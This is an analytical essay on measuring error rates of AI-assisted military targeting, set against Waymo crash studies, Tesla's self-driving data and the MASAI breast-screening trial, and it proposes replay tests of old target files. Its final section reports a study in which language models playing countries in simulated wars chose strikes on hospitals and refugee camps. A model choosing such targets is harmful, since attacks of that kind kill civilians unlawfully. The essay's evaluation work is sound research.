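| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

These numbers assume that investigators would have found every error. If they find only one in five, a clean record has to be five times as long, or 150,000 cases. By the same rule, a company that demonstrates its software on 50 targets without a mistake has shown only that the error rate is probably below 6 percent.

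### Telling two rare rates apart

A buyer usually wants to know whether software makes fewer errors than people, which takes even more data. Suppose people strike the wrong target once in 1,000 strikes and the software once in 2,000. The usual formula for the number of cases needed on each side is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives a four in five chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. With 0.001 and 0.0005, the answer is about 47,000 strikes with the software and 47,000 without it. (The match with the 47,000 in the table is a coincidence.) An army would have to repeat the Iran campaign seven times, half of them without AI.

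When errors are rare, to detect a halving of the error rate, researchers need enough cases for the worse method to produce about 47 errors. If that method errs once in 100 cases, they need roughly 4,700 cases for each method, and if it errs once in 10,000, they need 470,000.

A test needs fewer strikes when the outcome it measures is more common. Khan and Gopal found that a fifth of the strikes they surveyed in Iraq had killed civilians. About 200 strikes in each comparison group would be enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10 percent. This would measure strikes that killed civilians instead of strikes on the wrong target, but an army could do it within a single campaign.

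### Why one is a minimum

The interval from 1 in 530,000 to 1 in 2,400 is based on the assumption that there was only one error. But Cooper's figure of one was the number of open investigations, and other strikes may also have been errors. The UN mission found that a second American strike on 28 February hit a sports hall and homes in the city of Lamerd and killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility. Cooper had also acknowledged that the command had not investigated press reports of strikes on 22 schools. The next table shows how much the rate changes if such cases are counted as errors.

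| Errors in 13,500 strikes | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Minab) | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 530,000 to 1 in 2,400 |
| 2 (with Lamerd) | 1 in 6,750 | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 1,900 |
| 22 (if every reported school was an American error) | 1 in 610 | 1 in 980 to 1 in 410 |

The last row is an extreme case, because Israel was bombing Iran too and a blast at a nearby target can damage a school. But confirming Lamerd alone would raise the lower end of the interval almost tenfold, so the lowest rates depend on there being no second case.

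The one confirmed case is also not typical of errors in general. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls Minab the deadliest reported strike of the war. Journalists had satellite images of the school and a video of a Tomahawk striking the base next to it. Even so, the Pentagon took almost two weeks to reach a preliminary finding and had not published its report nine months later. Investigators are more likely to miss small strikes, as they probably did in Yemen. Reported civilian deaths in Iran were far higher than the toll at the school, so most of the victims died in strikes that drew less attention.

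Suppose a campaign made 20 errors. One killed 157 people and was certain to be investigated. The other 19 killed three people each, and each had a 5 percent chance of being investigated. The chance that none of the 19 was investigated is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 percent. In that case, the official record would contain only one of the 20 errors.

Nothing in the public record establishes that there were 20 errors in Iran, or any number above one. The example shows that an official count of one is unsurprising even if the true number is much larger, provided the errors vary in size as much as civilian harm incidents usually do.

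### Files that go out of date together

The intervals and the rule of three also assume that errors in different strikes are independent. An outdated database violates that assumption. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old. If nobody has checked a set of files for a decade, all the targets in it share the same weakness.

If campaigns of 13,500 strikes average three errors each, a rate of 1 in 4,500, and the errors are independent, only 5 percent of campaigns will have no errors. This is why the rule of three sets its limit at that rate. But if nine armies in ten keep their databases current and make no errors, while the tenth starts with a neglected database and makes 30, the average is still three and 90 percent of campaigns have no errors. A clean record therefore doesn't prove that an army's error rate will be low in its next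 war, because the army could start that war with a neglected database.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of cases. If strikes come in groups of *m* that share a source of error, the effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how alike the strikes in a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With 13,500 strikes in groups of 50 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 2,300, and a clean record would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 760. If ρ were 1, there would be just 270 independent cases, and the limit would be 1 in 90.

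An analyst also has reason to separate the first day from the rest. Planners can prepare opening targets years in advance, while many later ones come from recent observation, so outdated files should cause more errors at the start. One error in the first 1,000 targets gives an interval for the error rate of about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. But an analyst who picks the first day only because the error happened then will exaggerate the rate, as will one who picks the campaign because of Minab. The split would be fair if the analyst decided on it before looking at the errors, or applied it to many campaigns.

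### When one strike accounts for most of the deaths

Minab also shows why a count of deaths can be a poor guide to a pipeline's reliability. By the UN's toll, the strike killed more people than the 153 civilians whose deaths the Pentagon accepted for all of 2025. According to the senators' letter, it was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if their figure of at least 175 is right. Comparing deaths in 2025 and 2026 would mostly reflect whether a strike like Minab happened that year.

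Suppose a campaign has 101 harmful strikes, 100 that kill three people each and one that kills 157, for a total of 457 deaths. The largest strike accounts for 1 percent of the harmful strikes and 34 percent of the deaths. Software that prevented 50 of the small strikes would save 150 lives and roughly halve the rate of harmful strikes. Software that prevented only the largest strike would save about as many lives, 157, but would barely change the rate.

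Small samples usually make such a risk look lower than it is. If one strike in 10,000 kills 150 people, then 61 percent of campaigns with 5,000 strikes will not include one, and their average deaths per strike will be too low. The other 39 percent will include at least one, and their averages will be too high. Reporting the number of harmful strikes, the number of deaths and the toll of the largest strike would let readers see how much of a difference between two campaigns came from a single strike.

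## Driving and breast screening, where the human baseline was measured

Two weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, benvanroo argued that critics of AI targeting were wrongly blaming the technology for failures that humans cause, as people do with self-driving cars. The essay treats it as settled that Tesla's and Waymo's cars are both safer than human drivers, and expects AI to make fewer mistakes than people in targeting too. The evidence is strong for Waymo but weak for Tesla, mainly because Waymo compared its cars with the right human drivers. Breast screening is a closer parallel to targeting than driverless taxis are, because the screening software advises a person, who makes the decision.

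### Waymo and the drivers around it

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found 79 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 85 percent fewer with a serious one. (Benvanroo gives the 85 percent as the figure for all injury crashes.)

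Waymo has kept counting with the same methods, and reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The next table compares their injury crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96 percent |
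| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48 percent |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97 percent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86 percent |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82 percent |

Chance explains little of the overall result, since the 95 percent interval runs from about 79 to 85 percent fewer crashes. The counts for serious injuries are much smaller, about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and the interval runs from 85 to 99 percent fewer. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks it as unknown until it has the report, so the count of 3 could rise.

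### Matching the human rate

The human numbers in the table come from police records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers left out freeways, because the taxis rarely used them, and kept only passenger vehicles. They then divided each city into small map cells and gave more weight to the cells where the taxis drove most.

The weighting matters because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 6.5. If the fleet also has 3.2 crashes per million miles, it looks no better than the average driver, although its rate is about half that of human drivers on the same mix of streets.

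The AI's rate and the human baseline also have to count the same thing. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles are involved in a crash per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's figure counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the vehicle rate. Compared with the crash rate, a fleet that drove exactly as well as people would seem about 75 percent worse. Admiral Cooper's munitions and strikes raise the same problem.

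Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's researchers therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, in effect dividing it by 0.68. The air war on Islamic State required the same correction for detection probability, but here the number comes from surveys and insurance data. Without the correction, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The researchers made no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and the taxis still had 82 percent fewer of those.

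### A check by outsiders

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, accounted for unreported human crashes by removing minor crashes from the driverless cars' records, rather than adding the missing ones to the human records. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

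Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. The taxis hit the car in front 91 percent less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

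Both studies found that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers, but they sometimes disagree on how much less. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 76 percent fewer injury crashes. Different human baselines explain much of the gap. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use. Waymo's own injury rate for the city, 0.67, is still 47 percent below the lower baseline. But the two estimates for ordinary drivers in one American city differ fivefold even though both use police records, which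 suggests how uncertain any human baseline for air strikes would be.

Both studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and colleagues also rely on the operators' written accounts of the crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the accounts. The model classed 7.5 percent of crashes with a recorded injury as too minor to report, because the account never mentioned the injury. This is a weakness, but a small one for Waymo's result. Even if a third of the crashes that belonged in the count had been missed because of the accounts, Waymo's rate would still be about half the human one.

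A stronger objection is that a driverless car is often empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt. Jang looked at crashes severe enough to cause injury, deploy an airbag or require a tow. Somebody was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off even in empty cars, and that its cars have far fewer airbag crashes too. That is good evidence that its cars crash less, but part of the reduction in injuries still comes from empty seats.

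Critics could also say that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline but distinguish how people drive from how well they could drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re analyzed insurance claims and added a slightly harder baseline, people driving recent cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent cars.

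### Too few miles to count deaths

Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the distance follows from the rule of three (3 / 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover it.

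Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied similar arithmetic in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that at that pace Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality. The pace then rose so fast that by June 2026 the company had almost reached RAND's distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries.

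Fatal crashes are so rare that evidence about them builds up slowly. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate we would expect 1.1 in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo had none, which meant little because a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record. Over 271 million miles we would expect about 6, and a standard test would show that Waymo did better only if it had at most one.

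Waymo could show fewer injuries long before it could show fewer deaths because injuries are much more common. In the same data, human drivers had nearly 70 crashes with a nonfatal injury for every fatal one. Injury crashes are an imperfect proxy for fatal ones, but Waymo's cars also have fewer of the severe crashes in which people tend to die.

### Tesla and the wrong baseline

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and take over when needed. In that respect it is more like a decision support system than Waymo's taxis are, and any crash rate measures the driver and the software together.

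In November 2025 Tesla claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. Koopman objected in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the baseline was the average American car, which is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety equipment. Tesla's figures allow two quite different comparisons.

| | Miles per major collision | Advantage of Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Average American car | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |
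| Tesla with active safety features, driven by a person | 5 million | 1.8 times |
| Tesla using Full Self-Driving | 8.9 million | |

The second row comes closer to showing whether turning the software on makes a car safer. Koopman said it would give 1.8 "if the analysis were sound (which it is not)". Benvanroo's essay wrongly presents the 1.8 as Koopman's estimate of the real improvement.

Some other flaws concern which crashes Tesla counted. Its figure covers crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, but the national figure includes cars towed away without one going off. In a letter to the regulator released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators cite a Reuters investigation that found Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. Tesla also attributes a crash to the software only if it was active in the last five seconds, whereas the regulator's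 reporting rule goes back 30 seconds. Tesla's count therefore leaves out a crash if the driver sees the car heading for trouble and takes over ten seconds before the impact. It can also miss the worst crashes, because a car with a destroyed transmitter sends no data. Outsiders can't correct for any of this, because Tesla withholds the details of its crash reports and the regulator does not collect mileage.

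Tesla later adopted a better baseline. Its *Article 39* dashboard, prepared for European regulators, compares Teslas using the software with manually driven ones that have the same safety features, on the same class of road. In 2025 the cars using the software had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the road. Tesla acknowledges in the dashboard that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult junctions, and does not establish cause.

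These omissions could matter a lot, because drivers decide when to switch the software on. Suppose the software has no effect on safety, and there is one major collision per 10 million easy miles and one per 2 million hard miles. If 80 percent of the miles with the software are easy, against 40 percent of those without it, there are 0.18 collisions per million miles with the software and 0.34 without it. The software would appear to prevent 47 percent of collisions, which is within Tesla's range. The error rate of targeting software would look better for the same reason if an army used it mainly for planned strikes.

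Tesla also reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software. By Tesla's figures, the average American car has a major collision every 505,000 miles off the highway, so an average driver would have had about a one in five chance of driving that far without one. The record is reassuring about gross failures but is weak evidence of whether the software drives more safely than a person.

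Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show the feature to be more dangerous than manual driving, "Or not." I think the later dashboard makes it less likely that the feature is more dangerous, but the size of any benefit is still unknown. Tesla could largely settle the question by making the feature unavailable on randomly chosen days and comparing those days with the others.

### One hundred thousand women, assigned at random

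The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the country's ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

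Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, in age, health and even traits nobody recorded. In Somalia, the rules for strikes were loosened a few months before Maven was introduced, and nobody could separate the two effects. A change in Swedish screening during the trial would have affected both groups equally. The trial also tested the software and the radiologists together, so the results already include any automation bias.

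*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) gives the final analysis. The table takes the results of that analysis from reports by HealthDay (2026) and epocrates, a reference service for doctors, and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

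| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

In the MASAI trial, screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. False alarms were equally common in both groups. Two non-randomised studies had also found more cancers with AI, and one reported 32 percent fewer false alarms. The studies used different software and took place in different screening programmes, so the lack of random assignment may not explain why MASAI found no such drop.

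*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Doctors recalled 2.2 percent of the women in the AI group for further tests, and 1.5 percent of the group were recalled but did not have cancer. The false discovery rate, the share of recalls that were false alarms, was therefore about seven in ten. This is tolerable because a recall leads to more tests. An army that acted on a target list with the same false discovery rate would mostly attack the wrong people.

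### Cancers that appear later

Women whom doctors recall soon learn whether they have cancer. The other 98 percent get no immediate follow-up test, so a missed cancer goes unnoticed until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. If the researchers had stopped collecting data after the screening, their records would have shown no missed cancers in either group, and even a careless reader would have appeared to have a sensitivity of 100 percent.

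They therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These make up about 30 percent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and tend to be aggressive. The sensitivity figures count them as missed by screening. With AI support, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5 percent.

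Some interval cancers are not reading errors, because they grow quickly or don't show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. Counting all interval cancers as errors would therefore overstate how often readers fail. But random assignment should spread the undetectable cancers evenly between the groups, so the comparison remains fair.

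The difference in interval cancers was small. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12 percent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial met its aim of showing non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin the researchers chose in advance, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

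The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would have raised the sensitivity without helping the patient. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European position paper takes as a sign of real benefit.

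The trial's result applies only to the version of the software it used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening, the share stayed at about 45 percent. A test on only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement, but not that the update was no better on interval cancers. A new version of targeting software could look better in the same way if its developers tested it only on targets that analysts had already confirmed.

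### What targeting lacks

Benvanroo's essay concedes that the people who build and use targeting systems have published nothing comparable. Four things made the civilian comparisons possible.

| | Waymo | MASAI | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known number of cases | 271.3 million miles | 105,934 women | Number of strikes that software aided is usually secret |
| Errors that surface | Police, insurers and injured people report crashes | Missed cancers cause symptoms | Many deaths never enter the army's records |
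| Results outsiders can check | Crash and mileage files anyone can download | Analyses planned in advance and published in journals | Most records are classified |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on the same streets | Women whose mammograms two radiologists read | Usually none |

Armies could supply some of what is missing, for example by re-running old target files with and without AI. But three differences would remain even if they published everything.

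In breast screening, a missed cancer can take years to discover, while further tests expose a false alarm before it does much harm. In targeting, the false alarm is harder to discover, and it is also the error that matters most to civilians. A fighter whom the software missed may reveal himself by attacking, but a strike that kills a wrongly flagged civilian may also destroy the evidence of who he was.

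People harmed by a strike also have little way of reporting it to those responsible. A driver hit by a Waymo can call the police, claim on insurance or sue, and the company must file a report in any case. A family in Mosul under Islamic State could not safely contact the coalition that had bombed them. Monitoring groups partly fill this gap, but the army decides whether to accept their findings.

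Finally, armed groups, unlike tumours, study the software in order to escape it. In the hypothetical territory with 30,000 fighters, the software found 27,000 of them and wrongly flagged 9,700 other people, a false discovery rate of 26 percent. If half of those 27,000 learn which habits give them away and change them, the software finds only 13,500. It still flags the same 9,700 others, so the false discovery rate rises to 42 percent, although neither the software nor the civilians have changed. Waymo can pool several years of driving data because other road users are not trying to defeat its cars, but an army would have to keep measuring its software's error rate.

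Heavier use can also cancel out a lower error rate. Waymo argues that its taxis would have to add an implausible amount of traffic to do this. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, taxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased (1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6). Traffic is unlikely to grow that much, but Maven's daily targets reportedly grew fivefold. If strikes also grew fivefold and the share that hit wrong targets fell by 82 percent, the number of wrong strikes would fall by only a tenth.

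## Re-running old target files with and without AI

Researchers could judge Waymo's taxis and the Swedish screening software because they knew how people did without them. An army could create a similar baseline by having analysts judge files from past targeting decisions with and without AI. Ben Van Roo proposed such a replay in March 2026. He wants outsiders to run it and suggests RAND or CNA, both research institutes. Van Roo co-founded and runs Legion Intelligence, which builds AI for the Pentagon, and he worked around Project Maven from 2018 to 2020. He discloses this and tells readers to weigh his argument accordingly.

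### The guesses behind the proposal

Van Roo estimates that a language model makes each targeting decision at best 5 to 8 percent more accurate, and that 3 to 5 percent of decisions lead to an incident that harms civilians. Both figures are guesses. He built the first from estimates for each step of targeting and calls it illustrative, and he says the calculation that combines the two needs testing.

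| Step | Accuracy without a language model | Gain from adding one |
|---|---|---|
| Identify things of interest | 80–85 percent | 4–7 points |
| Locate them | 85–90 percent | 1–2 points |
| Filter out unlawful targets | 65–75 percent | 5–10 points |
| Set priorities | 75–80 percent | 4–6 points |
| Assign units and fire | 85–95 percent | none |

The unweighted average of these gains is 3 to 5 points. Van Roo must have given extra weight to identifying and filtering to reach 5 to 8, but he does not state the weights.

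In his second essay he treats the 5 to 8 percent as a relative cut in harm, so a thousand decisions would cause 30 to 50 incidents without the model and about 2 to 4 fewer with it. Cutting a 4 percent rate by 6.5 percent gives 3.74 percent. To detect that difference in the field, the formula for comparing two rates requires about 86,000 decisions with the model and as many without it. Each group would need more than six times as many strikes as the Iran campaign. That campaign also offers almost no comparison group, because Maven supported nearly all of its 13,500 strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson.

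The number of decisions needed changes if the gain is in percentage points, as in the table. Raising the accuracy of filtering from 70 to 76.5 percent removes more than a fifth of the errors at that step. If civilian harm fell in proportion, about 7,200 decisions with AI and 7,200 without would be enough. Only measurement can show which reading is right.

### Two verdicts on each file

A replay needs far fewer cases because both methods judge the same files. Suppose analysts judge 5,000 old files, once with AI and once without, and the results are as follows.

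| | Right without AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right with AI | 3,880 | 180 |
| Wrong with AI | 120 | 820 |

Both methods were right or both were wrong on 4,700 files, so only the other 300 help show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that was right on any of those 300 files, and we would expect AI to be right on about 150, with a standard deviation of about 9 (√300 / 2). It was right on 180. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, less than one time in a thousand.

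The error rate is 20 percent without AI and 18.8 percent with it. If these rates had come from two groups of analysts, each judging its own set of 5,000 files, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, because one group might have drawn easier files.

The number of files a replay needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / δ²,

where *d* is the share of files on which the methods disagree and δ is the difference between their error rates. For Van Roo's small effect, δ is 0.0026. If the methods disagree on 1 percent of files, a replay needs about 11,600 of them, compared with 172,000 strikes in the field. If they disagree on 6 percent, as in the table, it needs about 70,000. Pairing therefore helps most when the two methods usually agree.

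The Air Force's DASH experiments came close to this design, since people and software worked on the same simulated problems. But Henley reports only the share of viable plans for each, not how often one succeeded where the other failed.

AI can help analysts make more correct decisions and still increase civilian deaths. Of the 180 files that AI got right, suppose 150 concerned fighters whom the analysts had wrongly rejected and 30 concerned civilians whom they had wrongly approved. Of the 120 that AI got wrong, suppose 40 concerned fighters it led analysts to reject and 80 concerned civilians it led them to approve. Analysts using AI would get 60 more files right but approve 50 more civilians as targets. Evaluators should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

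An analyst who has already judged a file will remember it, so the same person can't give both verdicts. The organisers could instead split the analysts at random into two groups and have each group use AI on the half of the files that the other group judges without it. Several analysts would have to judge each file, or one careless person could distort the result.

### Files with no known answer

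The hardest problem is that many old files have no known correct answer. When reviewers rejected a target, usually no strike followed and nobody found out who the person was. Leaving those files out of the replay biases it in favor of AI, because it then counts the mistaken approvals AI would have prevented but not the new ones it would have caused.

Suppose reviewers once approved 800 of 1,000 proposed targets, including 40 civilians, and rejected 200, including 100 civilians. Analysts who re-run the files with AI reject 20 of the 40 civilians but approve 30 of the 100, so the number of civilians approved rises from 40 to 50. Because outcomes are known only for the 800 targets originally approved, the 30 new errors don't show up in the re-run, and AI seems to halve the error.

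Files that led to a strike can mislead too, because the truth is known mainly for strikes that somebody investigated. If 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators found 10 of them, a perfect program would warn about all 50. Evaluators relying on the investigations would count 40 of the 50 warnings as false alarms.

For both problems, investigators should examine a random sample of files, whether or not anyone alleged harm. Khan and Gopal did this on the ground in Iraq. For a building, later satellite images and local records may settle the question. This is much harder for a person, and evaluators would have to report a range, as with the undecided cases in Lavender's sample.

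Van Roo also wants to compare estimates of collateral damage made with and without AI. This would show that the estimates differ, but not which is closer to the truth. Militaries do not refine the models behind such estimates with results from real strikes, according to the CNA study *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022).

### Cases everyone has heard of

Analysts in a replay would recognise the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the car in Kabul and the school in Minab. Anyone who knows how a case ended will find the warning signs obvious. A language model may have the same advantage if its training data included news reports about a strike.

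Van Roo's own example has this weakness, as does the function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. He imagines a model comparing the Minab target's military entry, last updated in 2014, with satellite images of playground equipment, a 2017 news report on the school's opening and enrolment figures. A fair replay would use a model version whose training ended before the strike, and give it only documents that existed by then. The organisers could also ask the model about the place without showing it the file, and drop the case if its answer includes the outcome. Removing names and places would make it harder for human analysts to recognise the case, but might remove clues that they would have had in wartime.

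Planted cases avoid much of this. The organisers could take little-known schools, clinics and barracks whose use they have confirmed, and attach outdated records to some of them. They would then know the right answer for every file, including those that analysts reject. These files could also test for what Van Roo calls the "fluency trap". A database shows an empty field or a date of 2013, but a language model may turn the same record into a confidently worded paragraph that leaves out its age.

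Planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, as in a test of reviewers' catch rate. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software in an earlier Air Force experiment made subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Planted errors can also be based on real strikes. Just Security describes two, in Kabul in 2021 and near the Lebanese border in 2023, that killed people who had been handling water jugs. Planted files could include both water jugs and explosives, to see whether AI helps analysts tell them apart. If experts have to decide the right answer, they shouldn't know which verdict came from AI.

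### Conditions like those in war

An analyst will make fewer mistakes with an hour and a quiet office than in a war. According to figures Van Roo cites, a senior targeting officer can process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. A replay that gives both groups two minutes per target would test the software, but not how an army uses it. Running the test at several time limits would show how much accuracy falls as analysts work faster.

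The results of a re-run also depend on the software's settings. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool Palantir demonstrated in 2025 that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always uses the military's No Strike List, which can be out of date, but commanders choose the search radius and any other sources. A good result with a wide radius and ten sources would be little evidence that the tool works well with a narrow radius and one source.

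A short test may also make people look more careful than they would be in longer use. One officer began the third DASH experiment as a sceptic and told Henley that the tools had increased her trust. If trust grows faster than the software's accuracy, reviewers may catch fewer errors in the second month than on the first day.

Another option is a silent trial, in which software runs alongside current operations and the organisers seal its recommendations until they can compare them with what happened. This avoids the problems of hindsight and training data, because the outcomes are still unknown when the software makes its recommendations. However, a silent trial cannot measure automation bias, because no analyst sees the recommendations. It also raises an ethical problem if the software correctly warns about a school and nobody passes the warning on. The organisers could agree beforehand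 to release any warning about a protected site and to record each release.

### Where CNA expects AI to help

A replay has to test AI on the kinds of errors that kill civilians. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski drew on CNA's analysis of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They report that early attempts to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan failed because US forces assumed that civilians were dying because they were near valid targets. About half of the incidents there were misidentifications, which better estimates of blast damage would not have prevented.

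The researchers suggest starting with four kinds of alert. Each would need different evidence in a replay.

| Alert | Example | What a replay would need |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians moving into the area | Someone walks up just before the strike | Video up to impact, and the last moment when the crew could have diverted the weapon |
| Change since the damage estimate | New vehicles beside a building | The earlier and later images, with dates |
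| Mistaken switch of target | Surveillance loses a fighter's car and follows a civilian's | The whole tracking video |
| Protected symbols | A red cross on a hospital | Images from the sensor the crew used, since infrared can hide colours |

Australian forces have already tried symbol recognition in field experiments. The list is less help when analysts watch the right person but misread who he is. For such cases, Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that builds a picture of civilian life around a target. In the Kabul case, it might have detected that the car had stopped at an aid organisation, and an alert might have drawn attention to people near the car. The idea is plausible, but it too was designed after the disaster, and they say it needs much more work.

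CNA's earlier work gives a good reason to test even changes that seem like obvious improvements. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few of them harmed civilians. CNA found that this increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people. An alert that interrupts a crew too often could also make things worse if the crew learns to ignore it.

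### Benchmarks in simulated wars

Some researchers avoid the problem of secret files by testing language models in invented conflicts. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp.

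| Model | Crises with at least one civilian target | Civilian targets per crisis | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67 percent | 3.47 | 1.4 percent |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 0.6 percent |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17 percent | 0.90 | 0.4 percent |

The last column assumes that every country used all its actions, 252 per crisis. LLaMA-3.1's rate for the same behaviour is therefore 67 percent or 1.4 percent, depending on the denominator. A program that chose at random would have picked 42 civilian targets per crisis, so all three models mostly avoided them. But even one such choice is alarming, because attacking a refugee camp as such is unlawful.

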